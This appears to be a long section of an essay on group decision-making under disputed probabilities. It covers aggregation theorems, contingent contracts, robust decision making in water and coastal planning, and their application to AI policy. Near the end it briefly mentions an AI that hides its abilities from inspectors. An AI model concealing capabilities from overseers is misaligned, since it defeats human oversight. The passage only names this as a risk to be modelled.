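Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that a better formula cannot avoid this difficulty. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group accepts any probability on which all members agree and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. The only method of combining beliefs that always meets these conditions is to adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached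 a similar result within Savage's theory. Under some technical conditions, a group that follows Savage's rules and respects every unanimous strict preference must adopt either the probabilities or the values of a single member. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, no method meets all the requirements.

If an expert panel averages its members' probabilities of an AI disaster, and separately averages their values, it could recommend something that every member opposes. Gilboa and colleagues report that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed this possibility in 1968 and thought a group should trust the averages anyway.

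Mongin's analysis of the bridge helps explain why he might be right. According to Mongin, the impossibility proofs apply the Pareto principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. If the group has to respect only the genuine ones, the contradiction disappears. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler required a group to follow its members only when they all give the same probabilities to the events that matter. They proved that the group's probabilities and values must then both be weighted combinations of its members', so everyone can have some influence.

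Even a shared probability can be misleading. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private, the first putting his back before the second draws. An observer then asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer odd. If both answer odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and the right answer is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of case against the requirement of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, since people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know. Two AI companies could make the same mistake if each had seen one alarming incident, kept it secret and dismissed it as a fluke.

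The remedy is to have people compare their estimates before counting them as agreeing. Once the two people with white balls hear each other's answers, each can work out what the other drew, and both will change their minds. Mongin suspects that one exchange would not be enough in more complicated cases.

### Agreement that survives a change of beliefs

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a stricter test for agreements. Everyone involved must prefer the deal, and each must also benefit from it according to every other party's beliefs. The paper compares this with a looser test from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), which requires only that some single set of probabilities, perhaps one that nobody holds, would make the deal attractive to everyone. The duel fails both tests because no probability makes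 it attractive to both men.

A pure bet also fails both. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the stock market will rise by more than 10 percent in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each owns an asset that will pay a dollar either way. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the market rises that much and Bill will get both if it doesn't. Each then expects to receive about $1.33, even though there are only two dollars to divide.

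The tests do allow people with very different forecasts to share risks. Agnes is 90 percent sure that her start-up will succeed. It needs $1 million, which is everything she owns, and she won't risk it all. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance of success is only 30 percent, but offers the money in return for half the profit. If the company succeeds, it will be worth $10 million, so each will gain $4.5 million. If it fails, Barry will lose his $1 million and Agnes will lose nothing. The deal is good for Barry at any probability of success above about 18 percent and for Agnes at any probability above zero, so it passes both tests.

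Ada's start-up passes only the looser test. She has no money to lose, but the project will take her sixteen hours a day for three years. She puts its chance of success at 90 percent, which would make the deal good for both her and her investor, Babbage. He puts the chance at 30 percent. At those odds the deal is good only for him, so he is glad to invest, but if Ada were his daughter, he would tell her that the odds did not justify the work.

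The stricter test requires people to know everyone's beliefs as well as their values. The looser test requires only the values, which makes it easier to apply, but Gayer and colleagues show that two deals can each pass it while their combined effect fails. That cannot happen with the stricter test, so people can rely on it when they negotiate an agreement in stages.

Many people cannot give a single probability for something like a fast takeoff. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, allow for this by giving each person a range of probabilities. A person clearly prefers one policy to another if the first has the higher expected value at every probability in her range. In their example, the European Commission is judging a climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government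 puts it at 40 to 60 percent.

If the Commission wants to respect every clear preference that the two governments share, and to give weight to the interests of both, it must use only probabilities that both find plausible, here 40 to 50 percent. If the French range were 10 to 30 percent, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission could respect every clear shared preference only by disregarding one government's interests. Danan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker principle, under which the Commission must follow shared preferences only when both governments value the possible outcomes in the same way. It may then use any weighted average of probabilities that at least one government finds plausible, which allows anything from 10 to 60 percent whether or not the ranges overlap.

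The officials who disagree about alignment are in this second situation, since they accept the same table of results but their probabilities do not overlap. Building the capacity to halt is best at every probability from one official's estimate to the other's, so the government can build it without deciding which of them is right. But whether proceeding is better than halting now depends on the probability within that range, so the government must narrow the range before it can rank those two actions this way. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes the same limitation in a related criterion, which ranks one policy above another only if it does better under all plausible beliefs. Agreement that meets such a standard is worth having, but many decisions will not meet it.

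Shared doubt is no more reliable a guide to group decisions than shared confidence. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one state, Ann would gain 30 points and Bob would lose 70, and in the other these results are swapped. Both think that each state has a probability between 20 and 80 percent. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain 10 points if the state that favors them had an 80 percent probability. But in either state they would lose an average of 20 points. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always defers to shared doubts of this kind will usually have to ignore all but one member's values, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities. Similarly, if two rival AI developers each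 say they can't rule out benefiting from a race, that isn't a reason to permit it.

Regulators would struggle to enforce any of these tests consistently. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who allows every trade between people with identical beliefs, including several unrelated trades of that kind made together. If she allows two unrelated trades together, she also allows each one alone. Only a policy of allowing every trade meets these conditions. The tests are therefore more useful for judging how much weight an agreement deserves than for deciding which agreements to ban.

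### Contracts that use the disagreement

Agnes and Barry's deal is a contingent contract, in which what each side receives depends on a later event. Such contracts can be easier to agree on when the sides expect different outcomes, because each can give up something in a case it thinks unlikely.

Suppose an AI company wants to release a model now, which would be worth $100 million to it. The government fears an accident that would cost the public $600 million. The company offers a deposit of $1 billion, which the government will keep if the accident happens. The company puts the chance of an accident at 1 percent, so its expected loss from the deposit is $10 million and its expected net gain is $90 million. The government puts the chance at 20 percent. An accident would leave the public $400 million better off after compensation, so the government's expected gain is $80 million. Both sides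 can therefore sign without either changing its estimate of the risk.

By the government's estimate, the company is making a mistake that will cost it $100 million on average, so the contract fails the stricter test. It passes the looser one because both sides would gain if the probability were 5 percent. A government might reasonably accept the contract, since its job is to protect the public and not the company's shareholders. The deposit also gives the company a reason to prevent accidents. But the arrangement works only for accidents that the company can pay for and that leave a government able to collect. It doesn't address the concerns of someone whose main fear is that AI will take control from people.

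The fullest proposal for a public policy of this kind comes from climate economics. In *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, McKitrick (2011) addressed how to price emissions when nobody knows how strongly, or how soon, they will affect the climate. The rule ties a carbon tax to measured temperature, so the tax rises if the world warms and otherwise stays low. Suppose the tax is $50 per tonne for every degree of warming above an agreed baseline. A skeptic who expects almost no warming will expect almost no tax, while someone who expects two degrees will expect a tax of $100 per tonne. They can pass the same law without agreeing on a forecast, because the tax depends on the warming that actually occurs.

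Whether their agreement is genuine depends on what each would want if the other's forecast came true. A skeptic who thinks two degrees of warming would justify a high tax can support the rule in good faith. If he would oppose a carbon tax at any temperature and supports the rule only because he expects never to pay, his agreement is not genuine, like that of a duellist who agrees to fight only because he expects to win.

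Delay is a serious difficulty, because emissions affect temperature over lags of uncertain length, as McKitrick acknowledges. A tax based on today's temperature reflects the emissions of past decades, so it could stay low for years while new emissions commit the world to further warming. McKitrick suggests a futures market in which firms could buy contracts to cover the tax they will owe in later years. Anyone building a power station to run for forty years would then have to consider the current price of those contracts. If investors expected rapid warming, the price would rise before the temperature did, and investors would have good reason to pay for better climate forecasts. The remedy works only if investors trust later governments to keep the formula, even after the side that lost the argument has started paying the tax.

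Measured temperature also varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as volcanic eruptions. Suppose the underlying trend is 0.02 degrees a year and the typical random variation is 0.1 degrees. At $50 per degree, the trend adds $1 a year to the tax, while random variation moves it by about $5. Basing the tax on the average of the past eleven years would cut the random movement to about $1.50, but the average would trail the trend by five years, adding to the delay and leaving the tax $5 too low.

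A post on the energy-policy blog MasterResource raises a political objection. To be acceptable to skeptics, the tax has to start quite low, because otherwise they would pay a heavy and unjustified tax if they turned out to be right. If temperatures then rise, the tax has to increase sharply. A formula steep enough to do that would also magnify every random change in temperature.

An AI policy could copy the rule, for example by tying a levy on large training runs to the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. If that share rose quickly, noise would matter less but delay would matter more, since a takeoff lasting months would leave no time to average several years of measurements or let companies respond to a higher levy. A futures market might give earlier warning, but only if investors expected a fast takeoff before it began.

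### Agreeing on the policy and leaving the reasons open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way to act together, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on a particular decision or rule without settling the theory behind it. Judges often decide cases this way, and the approach also helped produce the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such an agreement requires no measurement and no bet on a future event.

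In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended such agreements for AI policy. They addressed the division between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people concerned with much more powerful future AI. They argued that the two groups should set their dispute aside when it is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem needs urgent attention.

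Stix and Maas base their case partly on the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel over nanotechnology, which culminated in a 2003 exchange between K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, divided the researchers, and they lost a chance to work together on responsible development. Scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War had more success. They largely agreed on concrete policies, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The third case, also a success, is a 1975 conference on genetic engineering. Three cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed" to the failure. But politicians plausibly find it easier to ignore experts who are attacking each other.

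They suggest several policies that both groups could support, including norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, and measures against disinformation. One person may want researchers to be careful about publishing because criminals could use their results now, and another because open publication could be dangerous once AI is far more capable. Both could also support restrictions on AI that manipulates people, one because companies might exploit their customers and the other because a future regime might make its values permanent.

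Mongin's argument does not rule out all such agreements, because the parties' reasons can differ without being opposed. The person worried about criminals still has her reason if the other person is right about future AI, and she would support careful publication more strongly if she came to share that fear. In the duel, by contrast, a man who adopted his opponent's beliefs would refuse to fight.

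People with opposite aims sometimes agree on a policy, even when they all predict the same consequences. In a second version of Mongin's bridge, everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. One group wants the first result and regrets the second, and the other group feels the reverse. Both support the bridge if each thinks the result it wants outweighs the one it regrets. A law that gave a government control over all advanced AI could attract a similar coalition of people who want the government to slow the technology down and people who want the government to win a race. They might vote for the law together but would disagree about the first decision the government made under it.

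Mongin distinguishes between what people prefer and what they decide. A unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate, whatever the voters' motives, without showing that the decision is wise. A coalition on AI policy may therefore have the right to pass its law, but it still needs another argument that the law will work.

Stix and Maas point out that an agreement may be too vague to be useful. Everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" and then interpret it differently, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests commits them to something definite. A vague agreement could even do harm by discouraging people from discussing their differences while producing no policy. They also describe these agreements as stopgaps. If two groups settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to a better one.

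Such agreements can also break when circumstances change. Because the parties have not examined their reasons together, they may not know which developments would end their cooperation. Suppose new evidence showed that criminals gained almost nothing from published AI research. Those who had supported restrictions only because of crime would then want to lift them, perhaps just when the others thought them most necessary. An agreement between people with different timelines could break in the same way if progress sped up or stalled. The parties could reduce this risk by stating at the start which findings would make them withdraw their support and what they would accept instead.

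## Case studies: planning for water, coasts and climate without agreed probabilities

People who plan reservoirs and sea walls face a problem much like that of AI strategists. They must commit money for decades while the people who pay for the work disagree about how much the climate will change. Since the early 2000s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, have developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. Public agencies have used it on real plans, and for some of those plans we know what the agencies decided and whether their opponents accepted the decision.

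### Agreeing on decisions before assumptions

Planners usually settle their assumptions first and then calculate which project is best. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), shows how this can go wrong, using a proposal to spend about $20 billion protecting New Orleans against the strongest class of hurricane. If such a hurricane strikes once in 500 years, the expected benefit is $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on which of two official discount rates the analyst uses to convert future benefits into present ones. But climate change and sinking land could make such floods five times as frequent over the century, and the true losses could be three times what insurers estimate. If both are true, the expected benefit at the lower discount rate is $46 billion. Side effects, such as new businesses or more people moving into the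 flood zone, could double or halve any of these figures, so the benefit could be anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

Everybody involved knows the assumptions determine the answer, so people push for the ones that favor the project they already want. Kalra and colleagues recommend that analysts first test each option under many different assumptions, and that the parties then try to agree only on what to do. They call this "agree-on-decisions", and the usual procedure "agree-on-assumptions".

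Robust decision making is one way to carry out the reversed procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes its use at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that relied on pumping 75 percent more groundwater and recycling seven times as much wastewater, and did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency reconsider the plan.

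The first step is to decide what counts as success. The agency's managers said the plan would fail if it cost at least 20 percent more than their best estimate, including the cost of any water shortages. The second step is to simulate the plan in many possible futures. RAND ran a computer model of the region's water 200 times, each time with different assumptions about rainfall, the price of imported water and the agency's own ability to deliver its projects. The plan failed in 120 of the runs.

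The third step, scenario discovery, looks for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. A statistical program searched the 200 cases and found that the plan generally did well unless three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share of rain soaking into the ground fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Because the scenario came out of the analysis, nobody had to argue beforehand about which futures deserved attention.

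The fourth step is to compare ways of repairing the plan, after which the cycle can repeat. RAND tested a version in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This change alone cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency adopted it and also decided to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water immediately, which reduced the failures to 25. Doing everything on the list at once would have eliminated nearly all of them, but the agency judged that too difficult.

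Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change accepted the plan. These customers had good reason to accept it, because if they were right, the gap would probably never reach the threshold and most of the extra measures would never be needed. However, this account comes from the institute that invented the method. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists more extensive evaluation of the method's impact among the work still to be done.

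RAND also applied the method to a dispute in which the main unknown was political. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress responded with a federal guarantee. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND instead varied that compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other unknowns, without trying to predict what a future Congress would do. It found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it may have had other reasons.

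### How likely a bad future must be

The Port of Los Angeles had to decide whether to pay extra for protection against a future that most people thought unlikely. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) examines this decision for the port's container terminals. High-voltage cables run beneath the terminals, 2.8 meters above mean sea level. They seemed safe because the highest water recorded in the past century was about 1.5 meters above the mean. The port could afford to raise them only when it was rebuilding a terminal anyway.

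If the port does not raise the cables and floods later become too frequent, it has to rebuild early and lose the remaining value of the terminal. Let *L* be the terminal's lifetime in years, τ the year in which floods become intolerable, and *d* the discount rate, which the study set at 5 percent. As a share of the cost of rebuilding, the loss avoided is

e^(−*d*τ) × (*L* − τ)/*L*.

For a terminal built to last 75 years, floods that force a rebuild in year 40 cause a loss worth about 6 percent of the rebuilding cost. If the floods come in year 70, the loss is only 0.2 percent, because the date is distant and little of the terminal's life remains. The study assumed that protection would add 1 percent to the cost of an upgrade, so it would pay only in the first case.

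Sriver and colleagues treated five quantities as deeply uncertain, including the terminal's lifetime, the intensity of future storms, and the date and speed of any sudden rise in sea level from melting ice. They sampled 500 combinations of these, and protection paid for itself in 173.

Scenario discovery then produced a description with three conditions: a rapid rise in sea level that starts soon, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and noticeably higher storm surges. Analysts judge such a description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of relevant cases that meet the description, here 109 of 173, or 63 percent. Density is the share of cases meeting the description that are relevant, here 109 of 113, or 96 percent. A description broad enough to include every case would have full coverage but a density of only 35 percent.

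The last calculation is the switching probability, the lowest scenario probability at which protection is worthwhile. It is about 7 percent, because on average the port would gain about 13 times as much from protection in this scenario as it would lose outside it. The researchers asked how likely the scenario was only after calculating this threshold. The scenario requires the sea to rise by roughly 2 meters by 2100, and two sets of projections put the probability of that at 14 and 16 percent. For the scenario to reach 7 percent, the other two conditions would need a joint probability of at least 44 percent, for example about two in three each. The port had never kept a terminal as long as 50 years, and the storm condition was at the high end of the evidence. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decline the protection.

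A port engineer who fears rapid melting can see from this what else she would have to believe for the money to be well spent. But an ordinary probabilistic analysis of the same terminal gave the same advice, so the advantage was in the explanation, not the decision. The study was a collaboration with the port's technical staff rather than a negotiation between opponents, so it is better evidence that the calculation can be done than that it can end a dispute.

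The estimate of 1 percent was also optimistic. *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that the port expected protection to add about 25 percent to the cost of an upgrade. By the formula above, that expense would be justified for a 75-year terminal only if the terminal would otherwise flood too often within about 21 years. Of the four facilities examined, only a low-lying road crossing merited serious consideration at that price, so the argument about melting ice mattered only there. Protecting the other three would make sense only if the port found methods between 5 and 250 times cheaper.

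### Plans that change course

London's flood defenses are the usual example of an adaptive pathway, a sequence of measures, each used until it is no longer enough and the next is needed. The Thames floodplain contains 1.25 million people and about £200 billion of property. As Kalra and colleagues describe it, the planners of Thames Estuary 2100 assembled several packages of measures, such as higher river walls, flood storage and new barriers, and worked out how much extra water each package could handle. They could begin with one package and switch to another if the sea rose faster than expected. They also arranged to monitor the main indicators and revisit the strategy every five to ten years.

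How early planners must start preparing for a switch depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose a barrier can cope with 1 meter of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 15 years to plan and build. Planners must start when the sea has risen by 85 centimeters if it is rising by 10 millimeters a year, or by 70 centimeters if it is rising by 20 millimeters a year. They still need a forecast, but only for the next 15 years, and people who disagree about sea levels in 2100 may agree on that shorter forecast.

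The Thames planners still relied partly on a best guess. They chose their preferred package by its costs and benefits in the scenario they considered most likely, then tested it in the others. Kalra and colleagues discuss the plan as an example of real options analysis, which values the ability to decide later. They class this as an agree-on-assumptions method because it usually requires agreed probabilities.

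The Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico, has been a harder test. *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016) summarizes a study by the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states. The analysts used the bureau's model of the river to run the existing management plan through 24,000 futures, and scored it on 26 measures such as water deliveries, electricity and recreation. Two climate factors, the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period, explained most of the plan's failures. Other uncertainties, including future demand for water, mattered less.

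The analysts used this to build pathways for the downstream states. One pathway prepares for flows below the historical average. It requires no new measures by 2020, but by 2030 it requires measures that yield 1.9 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic meters), and by 2060 it requires 3.9 million. Another pathway is the same until 2040, then switches to preparing for an even drier climate if river flows and reservoir levels indicate one. People who expect moderate drying and people who expect severe drying can therefore support the same measures until 2040.

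But the analysis also identified some very dry futures, labeled "transformative", in which all of these adaptive plans failed. The analysts suggested considering more drastic policies for them, such as wider use of markets to reallocate water. They also drew a map showing which strategy was best for each combination of probabilities. The existing plan was best for anyone confident that conditions would stay much as they were, while drastic measures might be needed if the driest futures were likely enough. Monitoring had therefore postponed much of the argument about probabilities, but one choice still depended on them.

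The states did not reach agreement when the Colorado River's operating rules came up for replacement in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of a draft impact statement, described future river flow as deeply uncertain and judged each set of rules by the range of conditions in which it succeeded and the conditions in which it failed. RiverWare's developers report that analysts simulated each alternative with 400 different sequences of river flow for the final statement. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition welcomed this approach as an important step forward. But *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported that the talks were deadlocked in June, during the worst water year on record.

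The federal government issued its own plan for the Colorado River on August 21 (Winslow, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*, 2026). The plan sets a ten-year framework but detailed rules for only the first two years. The Interior Department (2026) said it drew on proposals from both the upstream and downstream states. The plan imposes steep mandatory cuts on California, Arizona and Nevada but none on Colorado, and opponents can now challenge it in court (KUNC, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*, 2026). Arizona alone loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, 48 percent more than before (ABC15 Arizona, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026).

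A state could accept all 400 simulations and still object to this division. The simulations can show which rules keep the reservoirs from running too low, but not who should give up water to do so. In the Inland Empire, one agency served all the customers and spread the costs among them, so a plan that worked in more futures was better for nearly everyone.

### Disputes about what the problem is

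Some parties disagree about what the problem is, as well as about forecasts or shares. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, tried to extend robust decision making to such cases using the lake model, a standard exercise in environmental economics. A town profits from activities that release phosphorus into its lake. The lake can absorb some of it, but beyond a threshold that nobody knows exactly, the water turns murky and may stay that way even if the pollution stops.

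One resident might see limiting the lake's pollution mainly as a question of how much income the town should give up, and another as a duty to protect something irreplaceable. An analyst who combined both concerns into one score would already have taken a side. Lempert and Turner instead represent each worldview separately. They show how a policy designed under one worldview looks to people who hold another, and search for compromises acceptable under all of them. One such compromise might be a pollution limit that tightens when measured phosphorus reaches a set level. The first resident could accept it because it costs little while the lake is clean, and the second because it tightens before the lake is damaged.

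Lempert (2014) suggested a similar use of cost-benefit analysis in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*. The analyst starts with a wide range of ethical and factual views and finds which combinations change the ranking of the options. In the New Orleans case, an analyst could ask whether any reasonable discount rate would justify the project if hurricanes did not become more frequent. If none would, people who disagree about what they owe to future generations could make this decision without settling that disagreement.

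The lake study is a stylized demonstration, and its worldviews are part of a model. It shows that a computer can look for a compromise between worldviews, but not that people who hold them would accept it. Real opponents may refuse to have their values written as a formula, or suspect that the analyst has done it badly.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. In its next major report, the panel combined these scenarios with several climate models and concluded that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

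The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 to presenting climate scenarios without probabilities. He argued that a government needs to know whether warming of 5.8°C is a remote possibility or a serious one, because the two call for very different policies. If experts did not estimate the probabilities, he warned, people with less knowledge would, and some would treat every scenario as equally likely.

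Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities in nature from repeated measurements, but that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. Putting a probability on a scenario would therefore give a false impression of knowledge, and readers might stop considering the others. Kalra and colleagues cite a survey that gives some support to this worry. American economists gave ranges for the next year's growth that they were 90 percent sure of, but over 18 years the true figure fell outside the range six times, when it should have done so about twice.

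Later events supported Schneider's prediction about readers. A newer set of scenarios included RCP8.5, which researchers had designed to explore the effects of extreme emissions. Many studies and news reports described it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario generally required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, while existing policies already pointed to much lower emissions. They asked for scenarios to include some indication of their likelihood.

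Without published probabilities, readers were left to supply their own, and many seem to have settled on the scenario that researchers used most. Many readers will probably also take a single detailed story about AI as a forecast, whatever its introduction says.

The port study suggests a partial remedy, publishing a scenario with the probability at which it would change a particular decision. If readers learn that rapid sea-level rise matters to the port when its scenario is at least 7 percent likely, they have less reason to mistake it for the expected future. But the climate panel could not easily have done this, since its scenarios served thousands of different decisions. The port also still had to ask scientists for their estimates, however rough, before it could use the threshold.

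### Whether probabilities return unnoticed

Analysts who use robust decision making don't have to rank futures by likelihood. But they do have to choose which futures to simulate, and critics suspect that this choice introduces unstated probabilities. Sriver and colleagues say their 500 cases were meant only to explore what could happen, not to show how often it would. Yet they calculated the 7 percent threshold by giving equal weight to every case within the scenario and to every case outside it. They acknowledge that if the most damaging futures are less likely than the others, the true threshold is higher.

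A simple example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a cheap water plan succeeds if rainfall drops by less than 12 percent, and an expensive one is worth its cost only if rainfall drops by more than 8 percent. Analysts test both plans on futures spread evenly over different ranges:

| Range of futures tested | Cheap plan succeeds | Expensive plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| From no change to a 20% drop | 60% | 60% |
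| From no change to a 30% drop | 40% | 73% |
| From a 10% increase to a 20% drop | 73% | 40% |

Anyone who chooses a plan by counting the scenarios in which it succeeds would choose differently depending on the range of scenarios included, even with no new information about rainfall. An official who wanted the expensive plan would only need to insist on including more severe droughts.

Counting is not always necessary, though. One plan dominates another if it succeeds in every future where the other does, and in some where the other fails. When the Inland Empire's failures fell from 120 to 25, the improvement did not depend on how likely the cases were, provided the 25 were among the original 120. When each plan succeeds in some futures where the other fails, analysts can report where each one fails and leave out the totals. In the example, everyone could agree that the choice depends on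 whether rainfall drops by more than about 10 percent, and then argue about whether it will.

The range also requires less agreement than a full set of probabilities. People who cannot agree on the chance of a 25 percent drop may still agree that it is possible and that a 90 percent drop is not worth considering. Setting the range still requires a judgment about likelihood, but a much coarser one, which becomes a serious problem only when the parties dispute whether a future is possible.

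In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, the rule that usually accompanies the method. It favors the plan that does well enough over the widest range of futures. They ask whether the rule is plausible only because people tacitly assume that a wide range of futures is a probable one. They also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough plan when they could take robustness into account and still look for the best one. The second question matters for the Inland Empire's standard, which would count a plan that went 19 percent over budget in every future as a complete success, just like one that never went over.

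Mogensen and Thorstad support the rule with arguments from decision theory and voting theory, which they also use to decide which version of the rule is best. In approval voting, each voter marks every acceptable candidate, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If we treat each future as a voter that approves every plan meeting the standard in that future, the winner is the plan that robust satisficing recommends. Counting approvals doesn't require anyone to estimate how probable each future is. But the comparison again raises the question of which futures to include, since analysts can create as many dry futures as they like.

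Robust satisficing has one clear advantage over minimax regret. Adding an extreme proposal to the list can change how minimax regret ranks the existing plans, but it doesn't change whether those plans meet a fixed standard. A lobbyist who wanted a different result would have to change the standard itself, which is harder if it was set in a public meeting before the results were known.

### What transfers to AI

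Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that society is entering a period of transformation in which experts and officials are certain to be surprised. He writes that in such conditions, predictions "can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions." He recommends using several models instead of one, continuing to learn, and having experts and the people affected work out robust solutions together. Mogensen and Thorstad name AI among the long-term risks for which societies need such methods.

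The obvious obstacle for AI is the lack of a tested model. The port study could fit its storm surge estimates to about eight decades of tide measurements, and the Colorado study used software that managers already relied on to run the river. Nobody has records of earlier AI takeoffs. A model like the one in Davidson's report can show how different assumptions affect takeoff speed, but not whether inspections or a halt would prevent a disaster.

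Lempert, Popper and colleagues at RAND partly answer this by using a model to trace what follows from a set of assumptions, so it need not be accurate enough to predict anything. The port calculation was a spreadsheet that ran in a few minutes on a laptop. The insurance study used no theory of how Congress behaves and tested every level of compensation. Strategists could treat the reactions of rival governments the same way.

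The earlier example of a government that can build the capacity to halt AI development is simple enough to test the same way. When alignment is hard, halting now scores 60 points, while building the capacity scores 57 if a warning comes in time and 17 if it does not. If the officials will tolerate an expected regret of up to 15 points, building the capacity meets their standard only if the chance of a timely warning is at least 70 percent. They can then look for ways to make a timely warning more likely without settling how hard alignment is.

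But this result depends on the 60 points, and strategists disagree about that number too. If a halt would achieve only 25 points when alignment is hard, because other countries would carry on, every action would have a regret of less than 15 in that scenario. All of them would then meet the officials' standard, although none would produce a tolerable result. They would all fail a standard based on the result itself, such as at least 50 points. The Colorado analysts found the same problem in their driest futures, and the useful response is to look for new options, such as an agreement with the other countries. Even a crude model can be informative if people vary the numbers they dispute, but it won't persuade someone who thinks it leaves out the main danger, such as an AI that hides its abilities from inspectors.

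The Inland Empire's managers check their trigger every five years, and the Thames planners review theirs every five to ten. Rivers and seas usually change slowly enough for these intervals, but a fast AI takeoff could begin and end between two reviews.

Unlike people, water also does not react to a plan. Kalra and colleagues warn that a dike may encourage building on the land behind it, so that a later flood does more damage. AI companies and rival states would probably react faster and more deliberately than house builders, so a simulation that held their behavior fixed could lead planners to approve a policy that made matters worse.

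Finally, the water planners worked under an authority that could act without unanimous consent. The Inland Empire agency could adopt a plan for its whole region, and when the seven states failed to agree on rules for the Colorado River, the federal government set them. A national government could likewise set rules for AI companies within its borders. No such authority governs rival countries developing AI, so a plan that needs their cooperation would have to be acceptable to each.

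## Experiments and surveys: how scenarios affect judgement and where AI experts disagree

Many readers took an extreme climate scenario for a forecast. Separating action from probability therefore depends partly on whether people can work out what they would do in a scenario without coming to think it more likely. Researchers have rarely tested this, and the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of the literature on evaluating scenarios, reported a shortage of research. The few experiments concern fisheries, freight and factory production rather than AI.

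### What scenarios do to judgment

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. All participants used software that encouraged them to explore many varied options, but it showed one group forecasts and the other scenarios. Columbia University, which hosted the project, describes the forecasts as best-estimate probabilities. It says the test was based on the idea that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional, more adaptive options.

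The two groups explored the options in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to these people paying more attention to worst-case futures.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the forecasts are. Someone who neglects well-founded probabilities gives up benefits in likely futures to guard against an unlikely one, but she loses little if the probabilities are guesswork. Focusing on the worst case also favors some policies over others. In the earlier example of a government deciding about AI, it favored halting over paying for tests. Presenting AI policy through scenarios could therefore make people more cautious even if nobody mentioned probabilities.

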